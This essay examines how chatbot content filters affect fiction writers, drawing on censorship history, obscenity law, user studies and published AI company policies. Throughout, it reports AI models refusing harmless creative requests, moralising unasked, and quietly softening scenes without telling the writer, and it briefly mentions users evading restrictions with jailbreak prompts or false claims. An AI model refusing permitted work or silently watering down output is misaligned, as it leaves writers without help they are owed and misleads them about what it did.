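Yet Bowdler didn't think he had solved the problem. In his preface to the play (reissued by Cambridge University Press in *Othello*, 2010), he called it one of the noblest works of dramatic genius but "little suited to family reading". He explained that nobody could put Iago's supposed proofs of adultery in perfectly delicate terms or leave them out. He advised readers who still found the play improper to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet" (from the family's sitting room to a private one). This strongly supports the writer's side, because Bowdler wanted to cut as much as he could,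 and after trying that on *Othello* he recommended limiting who could reach the book.

Bowdler's name became a word for prudish editing, perhaps unfairly. Skinner, in a thesis on early versions of Shakespeare for children, argues that misconceptions have obscured the book's real contribution, which was to give children a Shakespeare that their parents would let them read. Its title page also announced the omissions, and anyone who wanted the missing lines could buy a different edition. When a chatbot softens a novelist's scene, she gets no such notice and has no complete version to turn to.

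Hollywood's Hays Code is a closer parallel, because the staff who enforced it read scripts before filming and asked for changes. The studios' trade association, then led by Will Hays, adopted the Code in 1930, enforced it strictly from 1934 and replaced it with age ratings in 1968. The Code forbade any hint of "sex perversion", which in practice meant homosexuality, and sexual relationships between Black and white people, so a strict reading would have ruled out Othello's marriage.

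Rules like Hollywood's Production Code changed what stories were about. In Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, a husband shoots his wife and gets away with it. The Code didn't let murderers go unpunished, so in Alfred Hitchcock's 1940 film the wife dies after falling and hitting her head. Because the death is now an accident, the heroine no longer has to go on loving a man she knows is a killer, as she does in the novel.

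Defenders of the Code sometimes say, with good examples, that it made writers more inventive. In *Notorious* (1946), as the story is usually told, Hitchcock got round a three-second limit on kisses by having Cary Grant and Ingrid Bergman murmur about dinner between short kisses. The scene lasts over two minutes and is more intimate than one long kiss would have been. In Lillian Hellman's play *The Children's Hour*, a pupil ruins two teachers by spreading a rumour that they are lovers. For the film version, *These Three* (1936), Hellman made the rumour about one teacher and the other's fiancé. The film still works as a story about slander, but it no longer deals with how people treated lesbians.

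These examples show what gifted people can do with a restriction, but not that the restriction improved films overall, since audiences remember *Notorious* and have never heard of the scripts that the Code spoiled or stopped. Hitchcock also knew the rule and chose how to get round it. When a model softens a scene, the writer may not know there was a rule, and the model has already picked a dull way of obeying it. A writer who finds restraint useful can ask for a scene that ends at the bedroom door.

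### What writers have told researchers

Researchers have asked writers and performers what hindered them when they used language models. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes how 13 published writers spent eight weeks writing short stories with Wordcraft, a text editor that ran on Google's LaMDA model. Google had trained LaMDA on conversations that people had labelled as safe and sensible. The poet Michelle Taransky found the software "very reluctant to generate people doing mean things". The short-story writer Ken Liu said that good writing is "transgressive" and so is a good writing partner.

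Ippolito and colleagues, who worked at Google, largely agreed. They concluded that a model can't be equally good at safe chat and fiction, and they suggested building models that let users set the boundaries. The writers, however, complained that the suggestions were bland and that the model kept losing track of the story. Most of their complaints had little to do with safety. One participant preferred older, smaller models because their mistakes were more interesting.

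In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023), 17 students from American master's programmes in creative writing wrote 30 stories with GPT-3.5. In one story, two friends drink too much wine and sleep together. When the student asked for more detail, the model refused because its replies had to be "appropriate for a general audience". In a horror story, the model made an alligator that had just attacked a woman look sad, as if it regretted the attack, and the student had to ask for alligators that were "unreadable and neutral". Other students complained that the model kept ending stories with a lesson.

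Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that alignment training caused this. They tested only one model, so they couldn't check whether a version without that training would have written a more convincing alligator. The model could instead have learned the habit from the many uplifting stories on the internet.

The comedians had the sharpest complaints about filtering. Mirowski and colleagues ran three-hour workshops in 2023 with 20 professionals, half of them at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe. Each spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then joined a group discussion. Participants described moderation as an editor that got to the text before they did. One said that comedians go through stages of deciding whether material is weak or offensive, and that the models start doing this "before you have a chance to explore".

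The filters also blocked much of what these comedians joke about, including sex, dark subjects and anything offensive. One had to find other ways of saying "terrorist" and "white supremacy", and several had trouble with jokes about their own identities. Another, whose act has dark moments, said that the model stopped writing them because it "thought I was going to commit suicide". That refusal is easier to defend than the others because a company can't be sure that a bleak message is a joke, although it could have the model check with the user before refusing.

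Mirowski and colleagues had predicted before the workshops that comedians would object to censorship, and they asked about moderation directly, so the complaint was not spontaneous. All the participants already used AI in their work, and the researchers thought this had probably made them more favorable to the tools than other comedians would be. The participants still gave the tools an average of 54.6 out of 100 for creative support, on a scale where 50 is mediocre. They also didn't think that removing the filters would make a model funny, because it would still have no life experience to draw on and no information about the audience.

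Taylor and colleagues held workshops over five weeks with 13 queer artists, who used GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3. Two participants asked GPT-4 for help with angry or critical letters to artists whose work had gone into training the models. One said GPT-4 made her letter "a lot warmer and less harsh". Most participants were more interested in testing or breaking the models than in making art with them, so they were good at finding faults but not very typical users. A fan-fiction writer in the group found GPT-4 "pretty good" at polishing her prose.

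All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models still refuse harmless creative requests, sometimes for reasons unrelated to toxicity. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests how well AI tools help design interactive stories, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 rejected four prompts as "violative cyber content" and kept rejecting them when the researchers tried again.

### Whether writers do cut

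The case for leaving the choice to writers relies on them to remove what they don't want. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a first draft of each story, on the theory that a first draft is for getting lost in the story and polishing comes later. The students did cut text from these drafts, keeping less than 35% of the draft in half of the 30 stories.

But one of them admitted to "often just going with the narrative the AI created" because going back to edit was unpleasant. There is also some evidence that performers miss unsafe content, which a joke can make easy to overlook. *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization* (2026) includes a survey of stand-up comedians at a theatre that stages shows in Chinese and English. The comedians were very willing to use AI, and the researchers concluded that performers may have difficulty spotting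 unsafe content while writing.

This weakens the case for trusting the writer, but it also weakens the case for filters. A tired writer who leaves in a cruel line the model suggested will just as easily leave in the sad alligator. So what the model writes in the first place matters more, and a writer who asked for cruelty at least expects to find some.

Not all writers want to choose whether toxic content is filtered. One respondent in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) thought that chatbots "should be perfectly safe and reliable" and never produce harmful or biased content. Someone who writes product descriptions for a living has little need for a chatbot that can write a convincing murderer, and could lose a lot if it produced an unexpected slur.

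Writers' organisations have mostly focused on issues other than filtering. The latest items in the Authors Guild's list of its AI work, from September 2026, concern its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. At a large writers' conference in 2026, PEN America held a panel that included Ken Liu and discussed companies that train models on books without consent and authors who use AI anyway.

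The clearest statement on filters is in PEN America's *Speech in the Machine* (2023), which warns that rules for chatbots could lead to "excessive restrictions", either on purpose or because developers trying to prevent hateful or false content end up suppressing particular viewpoints. The warning is a small part of a long paper that focuses much more on the risks of disinformation, online abuse and machines replacing writers.

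### Writing the scene without help

One reply to all these complaints is that the writer can write the scene herself. A filter takes away some help with a page or two, and many writers don't want that help. One of the students told Chakrabarty and colleagues that writing is difficult but "the challenges are why we do it". The comedians mostly used AI for structure and wrote the punchlines themselves.

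A refusal might even help a writer. For *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) built a chatbot that deliberately refused ordinary requests, such as writing the start of a story, and tested it with 22 creative writers. It might explain that an AI lacks human experience, or suggest visiting a park and describing it instead. Some versions first asked why the writer wanted help, and others refused with a joke. Whether the refusals made writers think about how much they relied on AI depended on the stage of the work, their beliefs about good writing and the part they wanted the AI to play. A writer in an earlier round said that a refusal needed "a reasonable reason". A standard refusal, which only says that the content is inappropriate, gives a writer much less to think about.

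The reply "write it yourself" works best for a skilled novelist who is missing one scene. It works less well when she wants help with editing. The participant whose letter came back warmer had asked GPT-4 to edit it. A novelist could likewise write every insult in the kitchen quarrel herself, ask the AI only to check the punctuation, and find that it had made the couple fonder of each other. The reply may also be unrealistic for people with disabilities. PEN America points out that AI tools can help them express themselves.

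Expecting people to write the filtered content themselves works worst for those who want to read or play. Much of the fiction in WildChat is fan fiction or erotica, and Gupta and colleagues think these genres suit language models because readers can ask for exactly the mixture they like. Fan-fiction archives already let people search by couple, plot and sexual act, and a chatbot allows even finer choices. Someone who wants a story to surprise them can't get the same pleasure from writing it.

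These readers are also a problem for the writer's side, whose argument about drafts assumes that somebody will revise the text before anyone else sees it. A person who reads a chatbot's story once and asks for another isn't drafting anything. Such a reader can still claim an adult's freedom to read what they like, but that argument doesn't depend on the needs of art.

### Whether a company can be a censor

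Companies can also reply that declining to write something isn't censorship. A publisher may turn down a novel, and the author can take it elsewhere. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) measured chatbots' policies against international human-rights rules on expression but acknowledged that those rules don't directly apply to private companies. American law may also protect the filter. PEN America noted in 2023 that US courts hadn't settled the question but might treat a chatbot's output like search results, which count as the company's own protected speech. If they did, a law that made a company write erotica could violate the company's freedom of speech.

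Free-speech groups answer that private rules can narrow what people say even when those rules are legal. The Hays Code was a private arrangement among film companies, and historians readily call it censorship. PEN America concerns itself with anything that inhibits open expression, whether or not a government is behind it. The Future of Free Speech examined six leading AI systems in February 2024 and found that broad, vague rules often led to undue restrictions, according to its 2025 report *That Violates My Policies*. By April 2025, some models had become more open. The report treats laws and company practices as two systems that together determine how far AI helps or hinders expression.

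Most of this work is about information. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, who works for the same free-speech group, argues that filtering matters more as people rely more on chatbots for information. This is a serious worry for news and politics, but it applies only partly to fiction, because a novelist can invent material that a filter withholds, while someone trying to find out what happened at a protest can't.

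Comparing filters to publishers overlooks two differences. An author whose book is rejected still has the book, while a filter stops a passage from being generated. Authors also choose which publishers to approach. AI Dungeon's players had chosen Latitude but were subject to rules that came from OpenAI.

A ghostwriter may be a better comparison, since a model composes the words rather than just printing them. Ghostwriters can turn down work they find distasteful, and nobody calls them censors for it. Their clients know they have been refused and can hire someone else. But a ghostwriter who accepted the job and made the villain apologise without telling the client would be cheating the client. By that standard, a company is entitled to refuse the kitchen scene as long as it says so, but softening the scene is much harder to excuse.

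## The case for judging each scene by its context

Some people think that a chatbot should judge each request by its context, which includes both the work around the words and what the user probably means to do with them. Similarly, a ghostwriter would usually ask what a client wanted a page of insults for before writing it. The chatbot would write "Nobody would notice if you stopped coming to school" for a novelist, because it is a good line for the bully in a novel about teenagers. It would decline to write it for a boy who wanted to send it to a real classmate, because sending it would be bullying.

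Judging each scene by its context avoids treating novelists like bullies, as a strict default filter does. It also avoids giving bullies whatever they ask for, as an unfiltered tool would. The difficulty is telling novelists and bullies apart. Courts spent about a century trying to do something similar with books, and some of the rules companies have written for chatbots closely resemble the ones the courts arrived at.

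### From passages to whole books

In 1868 an English judge defined obscene writing by its tendency to "deprave and corrupt" people whose minds were open to bad influences. Courts in Britain and the United States used this definition for decades, which let prosecutors win by picking out a few passages and asking what they might do to an impressionable reader. One such case involved James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which a New York magazine, *The Little Review*, was printing in instalments while he was still writing it. In 1921 a court convicted the magazine's two editors over an instalment in which the hero becomes aroused while watching a woman on a beach.

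In 1932 Random House had a copy of the complete novel shipped to New York and made sure that customs officers seized it, so that a court would have to rule. Judge John Woolsey read the whole book, and went over the passages the government objected to several times. In December 1933 he cleared the book, finding that Joyce had not written it to arouse anyone and that the dirty words were ones his characters would naturally use. Despite the book's frankness, he wrote, he did "not detect anywhere the leer of the sensualist". He also consulted two friends who had read it, and they agreed with him. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1934, holding that judges should look at the dominant effect of a book as a whole.

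Britain's Parliament put the same idea into the Obscene Publications Act of 1959, which also let a publisher argue that a book served the public good as literature. Penguin tested the law in 1960 with the full text of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's novel about a baronet's wife and his gamekeeper. The prosecutor told the jury that he had counted the four-letter words and that the most common one appeared at least thirty times. A toxicity classifier would have provided roughly the same evidence. The defence called 35 witnesses, including a bishop and the novelist E. M. Forster, and most of them talked about what Lawrence was trying to do in the book. The jury acquitted Penguin. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody knows whether the jurors found the book harmless or found it obscene but justified by its literary merit.

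The current American test comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), a case about a man who had posted advertisements for pornographic books to people who hadn't asked for them. Under the Miller test, a work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex.
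2. It depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
3. As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Under US obscenity law, a novel with serious literary value isn't obscene, however much it offends a jury. In 1987 the Supreme Court added that this value doesn't vary with local taste, so a jury can't use its town's standards to decide whether a book like *Ulysses* has literary value.

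The cases are a good argument against scoring sentences, but a chatbot can't apply the courts' approach directly. Woolsey had a finished novel and spent his spare time on it for many weeks. A model usually gets a few lines about a scene that doesn't exist yet, from a writer who may not know how her book ends. The Miller test also covers only sex, so it offers no guidance on a racist speech or a stabbing. And the courts were deciding whether to ban a book or punish someone for selling it, while a company is deciding whether its own product should write the book, and can decline without banning it or punishing anyone.

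### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI (2025) sets out its version of the principle in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The October 2025 text ranks rules by who can change them. Nobody can override a "root" rule. OpenAI can vary a "system" rule, for example according to the user's age, but developers and users can't. A "user" rule is a default that applies unless a developer or user explicitly asks for something else.

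| Content | Level | Contexts in which OpenAI allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Root | Non-graphic sex education and accounts of abuse |
| Detailed instructions for dangerous or illegal acts | Root | None, apart from limited changes to text the user supplies |
| Erotica, illegal or non-consensual sex, extreme gore | System | Scientific, historical, news, artistic "or other contexts" where it is appropriate |
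| Material on violent extremism | Root | Critical or factual discussion, as in news, history and education, but never praise |
| Hateful content about protected groups, such as races or religions | Root | Critical, analytical or educational use that doesn't endorse it |
| Abuse of an individual | User | Whenever someone explicitly asks, if no other rule forbids it |

The ban on sexual content involving minors leaves the least room for context and covers fiction. OpenAI's example is a request for a story about a school pupil having sex with a teacher. In the approved reply, the model refuses, then offers a story without sexual detail about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. A model following this rule probably could not write parts of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, whose narrator abuses a child and describes her with desire. This is a real but small loss to literature, and AI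 Dungeon's history shows why a company would accept it.

OpenAI mentions art only in its rule on erotica and gore, so its written rules give a novelist clearer permission to depict a disembowelling than a racist's conversation at dinner.

In October 2026 OpenAI replaced this text with a new version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is built around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style instructions so that style can follow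 users' preferences more closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

The new subsection may help novelists, because a model with access to memories of a writer's divorce novel has a better reason to treat a page of insults as dialogue. But in the 2025 text, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may cut a very long conversation to fit, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still access. By chapter thirty, the model may no longer have access to the chapter that explains the husband's anger.

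### A steamy story, a roast and a bigot's speech

One of OpenAI's own examples is a request for "a steamy story about two people having sex in a train". In the approved reply, the model explains that it can't write anything sexually explicit, then tells a non-graphic story about the tension between two passengers, Amira and Ryu. An explicit version counts as a violation. GZERO Media's *The sexy side of AI* reports that in the first Spec, from 2024, the acceptable answer to the same request was an apology and a refusal. The newer answer is more useful, and because the model states its limit, it isn't softening. It fits OpenAI's wider move from its old style of refusal to "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date that change to September 2025.

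The example is hard to reconcile with the rule it is supposed to illustrate. The rule permits erotica in artistic contexts, and most people would call even a bad short story art. If every story qualifies, the rule forbids almost no written erotica, since most of it is fiction. Otherwise, writers need to know what else a story must have, and OpenAI doesn't explain.

The exception most plausibly covers a sexual scene in a work with other aims. The request about the train gives no plot and no reason for the scene except the sex, so it would fail, much as it might fail the first and third conditions of the Miller test. A novelist might do better by explaining that Amira and Ryu are a divorcing couple on their last holiday, and that the reader has to see that they still want each other. But the rule doesn't guarantee her an explicit scene, and OpenAI gives no example of one it would accept. The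 company's plan for an adult mode also makes more sense if the exception is narrow.

In an easier case, a user describes himself as a short and balding computer science professor and asks the model to roast him. The approved reply compares his height to a mathematical function famous for growing slowly and tells him that he can count his remaining hairs using set theory. The model would break the rule by refusing. In another example, a user complains about a colleague who types slowly. Here the model would break the rule by mocking the colleague, because the user hasn't asked for jokes.

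This is sensible, but OpenAI relies on whether the user asked for the insults and whether they concern a protected trait such as race or disability. It doesn't mention whether the target has agreed, which is what makes a roast acceptable. A disabled comedian who wants jokes about his own disability could run into the root rule against insulting protected groups, and some of the comedians in the workshops by Mirowski and colleagues had this kind of trouble. But a user who wants to email a colleague insults about his bald patch satisfies the literal wording of the rule on abuse. Another rule might prevent this, but a rule that considered consent would handle both cases better.

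The villain's speech is the hardest of these requests. Suppose the novelist's next book is set in the 1930s, and a local politician gives a speech that turns a town against its Jewish shopkeepers. The speech has to be persuasive, or readers won't understand why the neighbours smash the shopkeepers' windows that night.

OpenAI's rule on hateful content gives the model good reasons to refuse to write a demagogue's speech for a novel. The rule bans slurs and any language that dehumanises a protected group. It allows depictions "from an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or educational contexts, but a demagogue's speech isn't objective, and fiction isn't one of the listed contexts. In OpenAI's example of acceptable propaganda, the model quotes a single line, labels it as antisemitic and explains why it is dehumanising. A novelist would have to cut such an explanation before using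 the speech. In a related example, OpenAI specifies that a disclaimer doesn't make a recruiting pamphlet for the Islamic State group acceptable.

There are also good reasons to write the speech. The rule allows some depictions if they don't "endorse or legitimize" hatred, and a novel can depict a demagogue without endorsing him. OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, also promises people the freedom to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions".

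A reasonable compromise would be a speech that relies on grievance and insinuation, with few or no slurs. Many real demagogues spoke that way, and the result may well be better writing. But this compromise isn't in OpenAI's document, so a model could follow the document carefully and still refuse to write the speech.

The novelist could also write the speech herself and ask for help with the grammar. OpenAI lets the model translate, summarise or correct text that a user supplies, including sensitive content, as long as it adds nothing disallowed. The model could fix the speech's punctuation but couldn't make it nastier, so this helps writers who are already good at villains more than those who struggle to make them menacing.

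These rules clearly allow the kitchen quarrel, because the insults don't concern a protected trait and the novelist has asked for them. If ChatGPT sends the couple to a counsellor anyway, the model is failing to follow the published policy. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick found the same admission in the 2026 version.

### How Anthropic and Google differ

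Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It has some absolute bans, including one on generating child sexual abuse material, but it mostly gives reasons and asks Claude to weigh benefits against harms. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's "rules of action" with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

Anthropic wants Claude to count creative work among the benefits it weighs. Claude's constitution lists refusing to engage with fiction and moralising when nobody asked as forms of excessive caution. It also tells Claude not to deliver a watered-down result while pretending to do otherwise, which it calls dishonest. The same standard applies to ghostwriters.

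Anthropic's usage policy, which governs customers' use of Claude, is much stricter about sex. The version that took effect in September 2025 prohibits sexually explicit content, including erotic chats and depictions of sex acts, with no exception for literature. A novelist reading both documents could reasonably expect Claude to write her demagogue but not an explicit love scene. OpenAI's wording suggests nearly the opposite, since its artistic exception covers sex but not hatred.

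Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rule out erotic content and gratuitous violence, "whether real or fictional", but Google also considers context, including educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. Because the guidelines rule out only gratuitous violence, they allow a murder if the story needs it. Deciding whether the story needs it is difficult, and the same problem arose in obscenity trials.

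### Whether a model can tell depiction from endorsement

Each of these policies depends on a model that can recognise when a text shows cruelty without recommending it. Today's chatbots can explain that Swift's *A Modest Proposal* is satire, but this is weak evidence of that skill because their training data contains so many essays about it. A newly written scene is a better test.

The closest research concerns people who quote hateful or false statements in order to argue against them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech, but Teaching the Distinction Helps* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that even language models that were recent at the time often confused quoting a statement with making it, and so flagged replies to hatred as hatred. Instructions that explained the difference reduced the errors. This is encouraging for fiction, because a company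 can similarly explain to a model the difference between characters and authors.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because their meaning depends on who is speaking. A gay character may affectionately call a friend by a word that would be abuse from a stranger. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Kezar and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on texts, built from 109 templates, in which LGBTQ+ slurs appeared without contempt. Gender-queer people judged whether each text was harmful, taking into account who had written it. The models did worst on texts that showed signs of coming from the group that the slur targets, scoring no higher than 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. A filter with this weakness would most affect writers using their own community's language. OpenAI's rule lists slurs as hateful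 content and doesn't mention reclaimed ones.

The *CASE-Bench* test (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used requests instead of posts. The researchers paired risky-sounding requests with descriptions of the situation, some of which made the request safe, and asked both people and models whether the model should answer. The situation strongly affected people's judgements. The models often disagreed with them, and commercial models in particular tended to refuse in situations that people considered safe, which is the kind of error novelists complain about.

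The systems of December 2026 are much stronger than the ones in these studies and probably make fewer such mistakes. The studies also used short posts and single requests, which give a model less context than a scene does. A chapter in which the politician's speech leads to broken windows and a ruined family makes the author's attitude fairly clear, and a current model can read the whole chapter if the writer supplies it.

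Part of the context lies outside the text, so better reading can't solve the whole problem. The line about not coming to school is the same nine words whether it goes into a novel or to a classmate's phone. In explaining why it keeps some safeguards outside the model, OpenAI acknowledges that the model "will often not have sufficient context at its disposal". When a developer builds an app on the model, the model can't determine whether there is a user separate from the developer. Woolsey didn't have this difficulty, because everyone knew that Random House was going to sell *Ulysses* as a novel.

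### Rules that writers can't predict

Critics of obscenity law complained for decades that nobody could tell in advance what was illegal. In 1964 Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he might never succeed in defining hard-core pornography, "but I know it when I see it". Justice William Brennan had written the Supreme Court's main obscenity ruling in 1957, but on the day of the Miller decision he argued in dissent that no definition was clear enough to give people fair warning. The next year, the Court had to overturn the conviction of a cinema manager in Georgia for showing the Hollywood film *Carnal Knowledge*.

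A chatbot that judges by context can be even less predictable. It may refuse without explaining why, and the writer can't appeal. Deshmukh and colleagues found that resending a refused request sometimes works, so the same words can get different responses, and a writer can't learn a rule from the answers.

Worked examples ought to help, as decided cases do in law, but companies tend to choose easy ones. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples in OpenAI's 2026 document have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The same is true of the 2025 examples on hatred. One user wants to taunt a gay schoolmate and another wants reasons to put Christians in camps, and hardly anyone needs help deciding how to respond to either. An example with a bigoted character in a novel would settle far more real requests, and OpenAI could write one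 in about a paragraph.

A fixed rule would be more predictable but often worse. If racial slurs were banned in any context, every writer would know what was allowed, but much of the dialogue in *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* would be ruled out. Vagueness also matters less here than in criminal law. Brennan worried that people would go to prison over a book they had thought was legal, whereas a novelist who is mistakenly refused loses some time and perhaps a scene. She is better off with a rule that is sometimes wrong than with one that always forbids what she needs.

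### Users who lie about the context

Anyone can falsely claim that a request is for a novel. The jailbreak prompts in WildChat show that people will put some effort into getting around a restriction, and making this claim takes very little effort.

OpenAI accepts that some users will get answers by lying about their purpose. A shopkeeper who asks how thieves steal should get an answer, although a thief could ask the same question. The company treats such deception as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and says it may act against the user's account. It also tells the model never to question users about their intentions when deciding whether to refuse. That is probably wise, since a liar would just give the right answer. But it means a novelist has to explain in her request what the scene is for, rather than wait for the model to ask.

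The Supreme Court addressed a similar trick in the Miller case, noting that a quotation from Voltaire at the front of an obscene book wouldn't redeem it. A chatbot can be held to the same standard by considering how someone could use its text with the story removed. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training of this kind. In its example, a user asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could be for a school project or for building explosives. The older training taught the model when to refuse, while the newer method focuses on whether the answer is safe. A thriller can show a chemist building a bomb in a rented garage without giving any quantities. Readers won't miss them, and without them the scene is no use to someone who only pretended to be writing fiction.

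Anthropic's constitution has another way of handling users who may be lying about their purpose. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that works best across all of them, so the model doesn't have to rely on any one user's claim to be writing a book. Most people who ask for a 1930s demagogue's speech are probably writers, students or teachers, and the few bigots among them can easily find real speeches, so the model should write it. But it should not give the exact dose of a poison, because even one murderer among a very large number of honest novelists is too many, and the dose does little for the novel.

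It works less well for the boy and his classmate. If most people who ask for a cruel line for a school bully are writing fiction, the model should supply it, even though a real bully will occasionally get one. The harm is limited because he could have thought of the line himself. A sexual story about a named girl at his school could hurt her much more, but the full name and school in the request are a clue to his purpose. The model can decline to use them and offer an invented character instead, which would suit a novelist almost as well but wouldn't give the boy what he wanted.

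## The case for adult settings that users switch on

A company could also make its chatbot cautious by default and let adults change the settings, so that its responses wouldn't depend on a guess about whether each request came from a novelist or a schoolboy. Each setting would cover one kind of content, such as sex, violence or abusive language, and would stay off until the user turned it on. Users couldn't change a few limits, which at nearly every company would include bans on sexual text about children and working instructions for weapons.

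The proposal suits people who disagree on many other questions. Defenders of default filtering keep their default, and the comedians who wanted to set the filters themselves get roughly what they asked for. But somebody has to decide who counts as an adult, so the company needs to know something about the user as well as the text. OpenAI announced the best-known plan of this kind in 2025 and has never released it.

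### Four ways to build it

The simplest design is a single switch marked "adult". Users understand it, and the company has to check each person's age only once. But it doesn't suit the novelist with the kitchen scene, who needs insults and a threat. The switch would also allow explicit sex, which she may not want the model to bring into a chapter about a divorce. Many other writers would have the same complaint, since about half of the story prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues found labelled as toxic had no sexual content.

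A separate slider for each category of content would serve a writer better than a single adult setting. Developers who build on Google's Gemini models can already adjust how readily filters block harassment, hate speech, sexual material and dangerous content, though they cannot turn off the block on material that endangers children. A developer could relax the filters for harassment and hate speech without changing the one for sexual material.

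According to Google's documentation, these sliders filter text by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how severe it is. A middling setting could therefore block a mild insult that the classifier rates as very likely to be unsafe and pass a horrifying threat that it rates as less likely. Someone who moves a violence slider halfway presumably expects it to allow a fistfight but not a disembowelling. To offer that, a company would need to train a classifier to rank scenes by severity, using many violent scenes that people have labelled.

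Sliders of this kind also don't change the model's alignment training, so the novelist could turn off every block on abusive language and still get a scene in which the couple agree to see a counsellor. Changing the writing itself requires a model trained to write differently when the setting is on.

The developer of a writing tool could also make the choice, leaving the writer with nothing to adjust. A company that sells screenwriting software knows that the text is a script, can check its customers' ages when they pay, and can put both facts in the system instructions. But the model's maker has to trust the developer, and would want a contract and some monitoring. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, neither developers nor users could unlock erotica. There is also a risk for customers, as AI Dungeon's history shows, because their stories may be subject to the rules of a supplier they never chose.

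Finally, a company can train or adapt a separate model for fiction. NovelAI advertises story writing without content filters, and encrypts stored stories so that its staff can't read them. Sudowrite, a writing tool for novelists, launched a fiction model called Muse in 2025 and advertises that Muse will write sex and violence. It also offers general models from the large laboratories, but a customer who switches to one of those is subject to that laboratory's restrictions. A small company can rarely afford to train a model as capable as the best general ones, so a writer may have to choose between a model that writes more convincing villains and one that keeps better track of earlier chapters.

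Among the large developers, xAI comes closest to allowing adult fiction without a setting that users must switch on. Its usage policy forbids sexualising children and depicting real people pornographically, but has no general ban on written erotica. Instructions for Grok that the company published in 2025 placed "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. This approach gives novelists nearly all the freedom they could want, but teenagers easily reached Grok's erotic companions, which illustrates why the other companies want to know users' ages.

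### How AO3 does it with labels

Fan fiction readers have managed for years with hardly any blocking. Archive of Our Own, or AO3, is a free site that a non-profit opened to the public in 2009. It holds more than 15 million works, nearly all of them text, and doesn't remove stories for being offensive. Instead, authors must label their stories. They choose a rating, from General Audiences to Explicit, and respond to a list of four warnings: graphic violence, the death of a major character, rape, and sex involving someone under 18. They can tick the warnings that apply, state that none do, or decline to say. Most authors also add their own tags, and volunteers link tags that mean the same thing so that a search finds them all.

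Readers search for what they like and exclude what they don't. Anyone who opens an explicit story without having changed their preferences sees a notice about adult content and a button to continue. The site bars children under 13 from having accounts, but it doesn't check anybody's age.

Warnings can give away plots. A playgoer who read "major character death" before *Othello* would watch the play expecting a death. AO3 handles this well by letting authors decline to say which warnings apply, so readers who want to be surprised can choose those stories and accept the risk. A chatbot could similarly let users permit violence without deciding in advance who dies.

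An AO3 author labels a finished text, whereas a chatbot's user would have to choose the labels before the model writes anything, so they become instructions. This could help users notice softening. If a user ticks "graphic violence" and gets a scuffle, she can see that the reply doesn't match her request. A chatbot could also label its own replies, with a line such as "threat removed" under the kitchen scene. This would take little work and require no age check, and the novelist would know what had been softened, which she can't see now.

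A company couldn't adopt all of AO3's rules. The archive accepts written stories about underage sex if the author labels them, but chatbot companies prohibit that subject whatever the user's settings. A company would also need more than a button marked "continue" to keep children out.

### What happened to OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults, starting that December. He hadn't warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had introduced a council of wellbeing advisers only hours earlier. Altman didn't specify what "erotica" would include, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*.

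OpenAI did not launch the adult mode in December and moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In January it began to estimate the ages of ChatGPT's users. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* describes this step as a way both to protect minors and to make the adult mode possible. The same month, OpenAI briefed its eight advisers on the plan, and all of them opposed it. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot and minors to find a way in. One adviser, thinking of people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the advisers that it intended to go ahead.

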